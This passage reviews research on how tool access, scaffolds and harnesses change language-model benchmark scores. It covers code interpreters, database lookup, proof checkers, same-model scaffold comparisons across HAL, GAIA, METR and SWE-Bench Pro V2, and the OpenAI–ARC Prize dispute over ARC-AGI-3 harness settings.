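| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH-512, the model did as well in eight attempts with the interpreter as in 256 attempts without it. It solved 15.4% of the whole set only with the interpreter, which is about half of the problems it never solved without it. It solved another 1.8% of the set only without the interpreter.

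The tool-using model had also trained on 10,000 extra problems, so the interpreter was not the only difference between the two models. Lin and Xu cite earlier research where similar text-only training raised scores on the first attempt but not over many attempts. This makes the tool a plausible cause of the gap at 256 attempts. A text-only model with the same extra training would have been a better baseline. Lin and Xu trained one but did not use it in this comparison.

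The interpreter also helped on problems that didn't obviously call for a program. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well a standard algorithm suited each problem. Even on the problems with the lowest ratings, the version with the interpreter scored about 9 points higher at 256 attempts. In one example, it used code to test special cases before attempting a proof.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

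A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by reasoning, so it must either have stored the date or look it up. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) uses a counting argument to show that a model's number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts it stores. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every set of facts it might have to store.

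Their test data describe invented people, each with a birthplace, a birth date, an address and an occupation. These have 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, so one person takes

log₂(7 × 16,800 × 213 × 100) ≈ 31 bits

Houliston and colleagues cite measurements that put the real capacity of language models at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, each person would take about 16 parameters, so a billion people would take about 16 billion.

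If the model can query a database, its size no longer has to depend on the number of people. Houliston and colleagues designed a transformer that recognises which attribute a question is about, copies the name into a query and copies the database's reply into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes.

The storage theorem describes a worst case in which the facts are unrelated. Real facts often follow patterns, so they take less space to store. The design with a database again shows only that suitable weights exist, so the researchers also trained small transformers from scratch. When the models had to memorise, they needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. With a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Models trained with a database on fewer facts than that still memorised them and did badly on new databases, while those trained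 on more facts learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen.

Memorising can also damage other abilities. In slides on the same research, Odonnat (2026) reports that adding facts to the weights of existing Llama and SmolLM models lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Odonnat also reports that teaching the models to query a database largely avoided the drop. *KARLA* (2026) notes that models store facts about rarely mentioned people and things unevenly, which suggests lookup should help most with questions about obscure subjects.

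The database in these experiments always returned the right value to a well-formed query, and a web search engine is much less reliable. Still, retrieval can help a lot outside such tidy settings. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) studied an agent that acts in an environment and can retrieve records of past experience. In an exploratory comparison with the same weights, retrieving those records raised the agent's success rate by 34 points. In the preregistered comparison, retrieval beat training the experience into the weights by 23 points.

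### Recognising a right answer

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a model solves a particular problem in 30% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

Without a way to check the answers, the user would have up to five different ones and wouldn't know which was right. With a tool that recognises the right answer, the system can actually achieve that 83%.

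The calculation applies only if the model has a 30% chance of solving this particular problem, which an average of 30% over many problems doesn't guarantee. A model that always solves three problems out of ten and never solves the other seven still solves only 30% with five attempts at each. In Lin and Xu's data, Qwen3-8B solved 35.9% of Omni-MATH-512 with one attempt in text and 47.1% with four. Four attempts would have solved 83% if the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, and 35.9% if the model solved the same problems every time.

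An imperfect checker lowers the result further. If it accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer the checker accepts, the 83% drops to about 73%. Even with unlimited attempts, the system would reach only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 81%.

Formal mathematics has a nearly perfect checker. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. *Prover Agent* (2025) combined Lean with language models that made many attempts and revised them using Lean's feedback. With up to 344 model calls per problem, the strongest version proved 88.1% of the test problems.

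### What the model still has to do

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person or a model first has to translate the problem into Lean's language. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) points out that Lean's compiler cannot check whether that translation is correct. If the translation leaves out a condition, the system may produce a valid proof of a different statement.

The model also has to manage the tool. *ToLeaP* (2025) divides this work into planning the task, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the response. Hao, Jin and colleagues found in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration and Activation* that models often fail at multi-step tasks because they know too little about their tools. Calling a tool more often doesn't necessarily improve results. Lin and Xu trained a version of their model to run code earlier and more often.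 It averaged 3.3 rounds of code per problem, up from 1.3, but its AIME 2025 score did not clearly change.

One of their examples shows how the model and the tool divide the work. A polygon has m sides of one length and n sides of another, and all its corners lie on a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), up to 100 each, for which such a polygon exists. The model turned the geometry into an equation with one unknown, identified that it might have no exact algebraic solution, and wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program calculated the difference between the two sides of the equation at both ends of an interval. If the difference changed sign, the equation had a solution in between. The interpreter ran the tests and printed 940, which the model gave as its answer.

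The answer is correct, but the program's test is not reliable in general. If an equation has two solutions in the same interval, the difference changes sign twice and ends up with the sign it started with, so the program misses both. That never happens in this problem, but if it happened in another, the interpreter would print a wrong count without an error message.

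## How much depends on the scaffold when the model stays the same?

The scaffold around a model can also change its score. Researchers measure this effect by running the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Scores differed by more than 30 points in some of these comparisons, while in others the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Gaps of tens of points

SWE-bench asks a model to fix reported problems in real software projects. In early attempts, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and a model such as GPT-4 wrote its fix in one reply. SWE-agent, a scaffold from 2024, gave the model commands for finding, reading and editing code, so that it could try a fix, see the result and revise it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites this work as evidence that SWE-bench scores move substantially when only the scaffold changes.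 SWE-agent's advantage over the earlier method came from letting the model work in a loop instead of replying once. Nearly all current coding scaffolds use a loop, so the open question is how much scores differ from one loop to another.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks, it compares a specialist scaffold, built for that kind of task, with a generalist scaffold that used the same general-purpose tools and prompts everywhere. The specialist scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce published research results, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small selection of software tasks.

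The leaderboard has grown since then. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, and Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, have collected same-model scores from it, including these:

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 6% (generalist) | 54% (SWE-agent) | 48 |
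| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench Hard | 42.2% (CORE-Agent) | 77.8% (Claude Code) | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CORE-Bench Hard | 37.8% (CORE-Agent) | 62.2% (Claude Code) | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CORE-Bench Hard | 28.9% (CORE-Agent) | 46.7% (Claude Code) | 17.8 |

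Opus 4.5 solved 35 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code and 19 with CORE-Agent. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 16 tasks. Sonnet 4's gap is only eight tasks and could be partly due to luck.

Donahue describes CORE-Agent as a generic baseline, but Kapoor and colleagues describe it as a specialized scaffold whose prompts guide the model through this kind of task. Claude Code is a general coding product, so here the more general scaffold scored much higher. A scaffold's quality and its fit with the model can evidently matter more than whether it was built for the benchmark.

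Across 64 same-model pairs, Donahue found a median score gap of 15.6 points. This probably overstates the effect of a typical scaffold change. For the pairs from public SWE-bench submissions, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest-scoring one, a gap that grows with the number of submissions. The scores also come without repeated runs, so it is unclear how much they vary.

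Some low scores result from faults in the set-up. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, the benchmark's instructions tell the agent to return a blank answer if it can't find the information. One scaffold's instructions told it to return an answer anyway and mark it as false in a separate field. Models given both instructions sometimes submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which was scored as wrong. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that roughly 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle caused by the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software library.

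### A test with predictions made in advance

Leaderboard scaffolds differ in many ways at once, and teams with different budgets built them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set up a more controlled comparison and registered its predictions before collecting the data. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question, in three scaffolds:

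- ReAct, a plain tool-call loop with no added structure;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing the progress;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

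| Model | Level 1, failed runs excluded | Level 2, failed runs excluded | Level 2, failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is Opus 4.7's 28 points, but its size depends on how one counts failed runs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Most of the failures came from an error in Anthropic's API, which mainly affected Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. In Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus completed only 82% of its Level 2 runs. It was right in 84% of the runs that the error did not affect, compared with 56% in ReAct. Counting every failed run as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points, and counting every one as right increases it to about 31. The 28-point figure excludes the failed runs, so it is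 a fair estimate only if they were no harder than the rest, which nobody can check.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28 points therefore combine the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of structure alone. At Level 2, Gemini scored 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% in planner-then-executor. At Level 1, GPT-5.5 scored 84.3% and 84.9% in the same two scaffolds. Structure alone can change one model's score by more than 10 points and barely affect another's. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a model that plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

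### Comparisons that found almost nothing

METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Readers of its results often suspect that its simple scaffolds hold models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one.

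To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR randomly resampled the results many times and recomputed both time horizons for each bootstrap sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly what we would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is well short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

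METR also checked whether the products had run out of tokens. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. Some of the products' failures came from behaviour suited to working with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do further work, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes reached the end of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could make the products moderately better, so its test does not show the most they could achieve.

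Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a larger null result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three models with public weights on 642 software tasks, with internet access blocked so that agents could not copy published fixes. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single shell tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit.

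| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six score differences between scaffolds is statistically significant, and it is 1.7 points. Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points overall and by much more on hard tasks. Of 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues class as hard, Inkling solved 21 (41%) in Pi and 32 (63%) in OpenCode.

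Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. With the same model, accuracy differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and all but the largest of these gaps were compatible with no difference. An 8-point gap is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

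### Why the same product helps in one test and not in another

Opus 4.5 in Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by 35.6 points but roughly tied with METR's ReAct. The two comparisons used the same model and product, possibly in different versions, but different tasks and alternative scaffolds. The gap between two scaffolds depends as much on how weak the worse one is as on how strong the better one is. METR also compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did the reverse.

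The gap between scaffolds probably also depends on how much competition there is on a type of task. In Donahue's collection, the median gap is 31 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 8 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. Donahue attributes this to web scaffolds converging on a few designs, while on the software benchmark purpose-built scaffolds are still compared with a generic one.

When a model scores close to 100% in two scaffolds, the gap between those scores must be small. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in Pi and 2.3% in OpenCode, so switching from Pi to OpenCode cut its failures by about 43%. The same switch cut Inkling's failures by about 47%, a similar proportion, although Inkling's gain in percentage points was more than four times as large as Kimi K3's.

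### Differences in tokens and money

Vats and Golev found that scaffolds differed up to 40-fold in the tokens they used per solved task, though their accuracy differed by no more than 8 points. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out. These patterns appeared with both models, so the scaffolds probably caused them.

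Dan and colleagues found a smaller difference. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. A scaffold that keeps irrelevant text in the history sends that text to the model again at every step.

A scaffold that raises a model's score can either lower or raise the cost of running it. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a scaffold that shortened the history and checked the model's work raised GPT-5.4's score from 55.0% to 63.5% and cut its cost from $34 to $23. The same scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5% but increased its cost from $13 to $21. In Starace's study, ReAct made about three times as many tool calls at Level 2 as planner-then-executor. The cost of a correct answer in that study ranged from $0.23 for Gemini in planner-then-executor to $1.20 for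 Sonnet in Planner-Actor-Rater. That range reflects differences between models as well as scaffolds, and the crashed runs inflate its upper end.

The largest estimate comes from Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data on 18 models. They report that switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist can, in the strongest cases, make a given accuracy about 100 times cheaper to reach, which they compare with roughly two years of falling prices for AI models. Kapoor and colleagues found that the generalist was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they compared the cost of running the same model rather than the cost of reaching the same accuracy. A scaffold that is cheaper to run with a given model can still be the more expensive way to reach a given score if it needs a much more expensive model to do so.

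Under a fixed token budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens may exhaust them before it finishes a task. An evaluator who reports only the pass rate would then record a difference in efficiency as a difference in ability.

### Dividing the variance between model and scaffold

A gap measured on one model can't tell us whether the scaffold matters more than the choice of model. For that, an experiment needs at least two models and two scaffolds, with every combination tested on the same tasks. This is called a factorial design. Zhang and colleagues split the variance of the resulting scores into three parts:

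variance of the scores = variance of the model averages + variance of the scaffold averages + interaction

A model's average is its mean score over all scaffolds, and a scaffold's average is its mean score over all models. The interaction is the variation in scores that remains after accounting for both averages, and it arises when a scaffold helps some models more than others.

The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified Mini make a small example:

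| | SWE-agent | Generalist | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Scaffold average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The model averages lie 11 points above and below the overall mean of 40, which gives a variance of 11² = 121. The scaffold averages lie 17 points above and below it, which gives 17² = 289. The four scores themselves have a variance of

(28² + 6² + 6² + 28²) / 4 = 410

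The scaffold accounts for about 70% of the variance (289 of 410) and the model for about 30% (121 of 410). Together they add up to the total, so the interaction is zero.

Dan and colleagues report very different figures. In their experiment, the model explains 2.65% of the variance, about nine times as much as the scaffold, which explains 0.29%. The interaction between model and scaffold explains 0.36%, and the identity of the task explains 31.7%. The remaining 65% is variation from one task and run to the next.

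The percentages are so small because Dan and colleagues split the variance of single outcomes, where each attempt at a task counts as 0 or 1. Most of that variance comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck. The calculation for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 starts from average scores, which have already smoothed out both. Applying the same calculation to the nine average scores from SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives 80% for the model, 9% for the scaffold and 11% for the interaction. These percentages are much larger, but the ratio of model to scaffold is still about nine to one. Only this ratio can therefore be compared between the two kinds of analysis, and the scaffold still accounts for more variance than the model in the Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 analysis but less in Dan and colleagues' analysis.

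The findings differ because the scaffold's share depends on which scaffolds and models are compared, so no single percentage applies to scaffolds in general. The generalist scaffold was very weak on software tasks, so changing it moved the scores a lot. SWE-Bench Pro V2 compared three competent scaffolds, and one of its models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the other two. Adding a fourth, badly built scaffold would raise the scaffold's share, and replacing Inkling with a third strong model would lower the model's share.

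Gundlach and colleagues tried to use the whole leaderboard to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. The benchmark and the price of the run together explained about half of the variance. Adding the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the model did. However, most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Many of the comparisons also use the same generalist scaffold as their baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline would change the results.

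### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues generalize from such evidence in what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They claim that when leading models of similar ability attempt long tasks with many steps of tool use and error recovery, the variance between scaffolds is often comparable to or larger than the variance between models. As an example of a long task, an investment-banking task in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) takes a banker five hours on average, and an agent may call its model up to 539 times to finish one.

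The theoretical argument comes from control engineering. A model receives only the context that the scaffold builds, and it keeps information from earlier steps only if the scaffold carries it over. Zhang and colleagues infer that reliability over many steps depends on three properties of the scaffold: stability (whether the run keeps moving towards its goal), context drift (how quickly relevant information drops out of the context), and control lag (the number of steps between detecting an error and correcting it). They argue that a better model makes fewer errors but cannot repair a scaffold that never reports them.

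This argument shows that a model needs some scaffold for long tasks, but not that reasonable scaffolds differ much, which the thesis requires. A model with a shell can reopen a file that the scaffold has dropped from the context, or save notes for itself, so drift depends partly on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured none of the three properties in their experiment.

The experiment tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and ran each combination twice. The minimal scaffold kept the full history, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold condensed the history, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full scaffold also checked each step and returned to an earlier state if something went wrong.

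| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models. Using the same split as in the earlier examples, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation in the nine scores, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

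In the logs, models using the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The improved scaffold seems to have raised scores by narrowing what the models tried, and the full scaffold by catching failed edits and test commands that tested nothing, which the models had otherwise treated as progress.

The design favours the thesis, though, because Zhang and colleagues picked three models that a public leaderboard rated almost equally, at 44.6 to 45.4, and built the scaffolds to range from bare to elaborate. Leaving out the minimal scaffold lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. The scaffold still matters more, but the size of the ratio depends on how poor the weakest scaffold is. Zhang and colleagues say that 7.8 is not universal.

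Zhang and colleagues also say that an experiment on long tasks would count against their thesis if scores varied more between comparable models than between scaffolds. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment meets this condition only if Inkling counts as comparable to the other two models. Without Inkling, nearly all the remaining differences are within the range of chance, so they support neither side. If models count as comparable when their scores are close, then the variance between them is small by definition, and almost any sizeable scaffold effect will exceed it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a test of comparability that doesn't itself depend on scaffolds.

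Their practical advice doesn't depend on the thesis. A benchmark should either give every model the same disclosed scaffold or vary models and scaffolds together. The smallest useful design has two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, budget and stopping rules held constant. This need not be expensive, since their grid of nine combinations cost about $216 in model fees.

### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

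Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for a stronger model, which might plan, check its work and recover from errors without help. The results on the easier GAIA questions fit this prediction. With the failed runs excluded, the gap falls from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The gap does not show the same decline on the harder questions, where it is 26, 22 and 28 points. This is probably because Opus solves most of the easier questions in any scaffold and has little left to gain, but still makes mistakes on the harder ones that a scaffold can prevent.

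Donahue also finds no decline in the gap. Among 44 same-model pairs, it rises by 0.24 points for each point on an index of general model ability, and among all 64 pairs it rises by 2.6 points for each year later the model was released. These trends are weak, and Donahue gives no margin of error for them. They could also reflect changes in which scaffolds people submit to leaderboards. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent grew from 17.8 points with Sonnet 4 to 35.6 with Opus 4.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic might train Claude inside its own product and adjust each to suit the other, but they say their data can't confirm this.

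METR has seen no sign of such growth. In earlier tests of Claude Code and Codex with other models, from Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also found no major improvement over its own scaffolds. Good simple agent loops seem to have kept pace with these products on METR's tasks.

None of these studies tests a fixed set of scaffolds on tasks that stay equally difficult as models improve. A shrinking gap may therefore only mean that the test has become too easy, while a growing gap may mean that developers have written new scaffolds for new models and left the old baseline unchanged.

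### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

If a better scaffold raised every model's score equally, a leaderboard would still rank the models correctly. But whether two models benefit equally can depend on the scale. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both gain 34 points from SWE-agent, yet it multiplies Sonnet's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 4.1 and GPT-5's by about 6.2.

In other comparisons, the ranking of scaffolds or models changes whatever scale is used. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models with SeeAct. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that switching among the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, shifts one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changes the ranking of models.

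In Starace's study, which model did better on Level 2 depended on both the scaffold and how missing data were treated. In ReAct, Gemini beat Opus by about 69% to 56%. In Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus led by 84% to 75% when runs spoiled by the interface error were excluded. If those runs are counted as wrong, Opus scores about 70% and Gemini stays ahead.

Zhang and colleagues compare two models at a time on two scaffolds, and find that the models' order reverses in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum possible, because any pair of models must have the same order on at least two of the three scaffolds. But several of the reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, and three remain if leads that small are ignored.

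Gundlach and colleagues measured ranking stability with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Adding 1 to τ and dividing by 2 gives the chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order. On GAIA, τ between the generalist scaffold and a research scaffold was 0.17, so the chance was about 58%, slightly better than a coin toss. Rankings were much more stable on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code was negative. Donahue's three Claude models keep their order on the same two scaffolds, so the negative figure must come from other models or settings. Few models were run in Claude Code, so one or two of them could have made the correlation negative.

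According to Starace's summary, Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rankings stable. This is compatible with the reversals found elsewhere, because models of very different ability will usually keep their order, while models a few points apart can easily swap. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling came last in all three scaffolds, but Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 in two and narrowly lost in the third.

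Another approach is to estimate separate abilities for models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Ge and colleagues (2026) that does this with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the idea is:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

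This formula would let an evaluator predict how a model will perform in a scaffold it hasn't been tested with, and compare models tested in different scaffolds. But it assumes that a good scaffold helps every model by the same amount on this scale, so the models' ranking would change between scaffolds only by chance. On Online Mind2Web, each developer's models score best with a different scaffold. The formula can't represent that pattern without an extra term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together, and estimating that term requires testing the combination itself.

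## Which score counts as the model's own?

Anyone who estimates a model's ability separately from its scaffold's must first decide which parts belong to the model. In 2026 OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of general intelligence, publicly disagreed about one such part, the model's memory of its earlier reasoning. Their dispute concerned a single benchmark, but its scores differ so much between set-ups that it is a good test case for general accounts of what a model can do by itself.

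### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a few actions, such as moving in four directions or clicking a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a prize competition.

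As the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a model scores well on a level by solving it in few actions:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels carry more weight, and each game's score is capped at 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length or call a tool a hundred times without losing points.

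The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it, so 100% means playing every level as efficiently as a typical successful player. According to the table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players solved every level in only 145 of 342 attempts at the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers completed each one.

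### Reasoning that disappeared after every move

Early scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning traces and attributed the failures to the models. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect but kept returning to other theories, comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on what it had found.

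OpenAI found another possible cause when it investigated the 7.8% score of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and inferences behind those moves, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 boards.

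OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. The model's reasoning stayed in the conversation from one move to the next, and the harness compacted long histories, as Codex does, instead of dropping their oldest messages. Together, the two changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

A model that loses all its plans after each move will naturally keep returning to questions it has already settled, so some of what ARC Prize attributed to GPT-5.5's way of thinking may have come from the harness. It is hard to say how much, because ARC Prize based its description on separate runs in which the model was prompted to explain its thinking more fully.

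### The reasons on each side

ARC Prize had explained why it uses a minimal harness when it launched the benchmark. Scores are comparable if every model gets the same prompt and interface. A scaffold built for these games also brings in its builders' knowledge, which ARC Prize demonstrated with one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human solutions. Such scaffolds may not work on new games. With one built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

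OpenAI argues that its models are trained to reason with access to their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way. A harness that deletes this reasoning therefore tests a model under conditions that it wasn't trained for and that OpenAI's own products never use.

ARC Prize's worry about builders' knowledge does not apply to OpenAI's two settings, since neither contains any information about the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but called general settings fair if they are open to every user of a developer's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. The objection about comparability remains, as Chollet conceded that different settings for different developers create "a potential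 parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the higher figure. The headline comparison with Claude Opus 5, which then led the official leaderboard with 30.2%, is also weak evidence about which model is better, because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while the leaderboard uses the semi-private ones. It isn't clear which set is easier, since *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder.

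### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself on the semi-private games, using OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

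| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. Scores in the Standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending heavily on reasoning effort, while those in the Provider Adapter stay between 96.7% and 99.9%. The second range is narrow partly because of a ceiling effect, and harder games might well separate the effort levels there too.

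In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with private reasoning switched off as with it set to low effort. This may be because the harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. With reasoning off, any thinking the model does has to go into the reply, so it is still available on the next move. At low effort, the model may do its thinking in the private reasoning that the harness discards. ARC Prize reports one run per setting, so luck may account for part of the 17.7-point difference.

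The higher-scoring runs also cost less. The six Provider Adapter runs cost between about $17,000 and $23,000 each, and the Standard runs between $26,000 and $50,000. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter, where it could keep its conclusions instead of deriving them again on every move.

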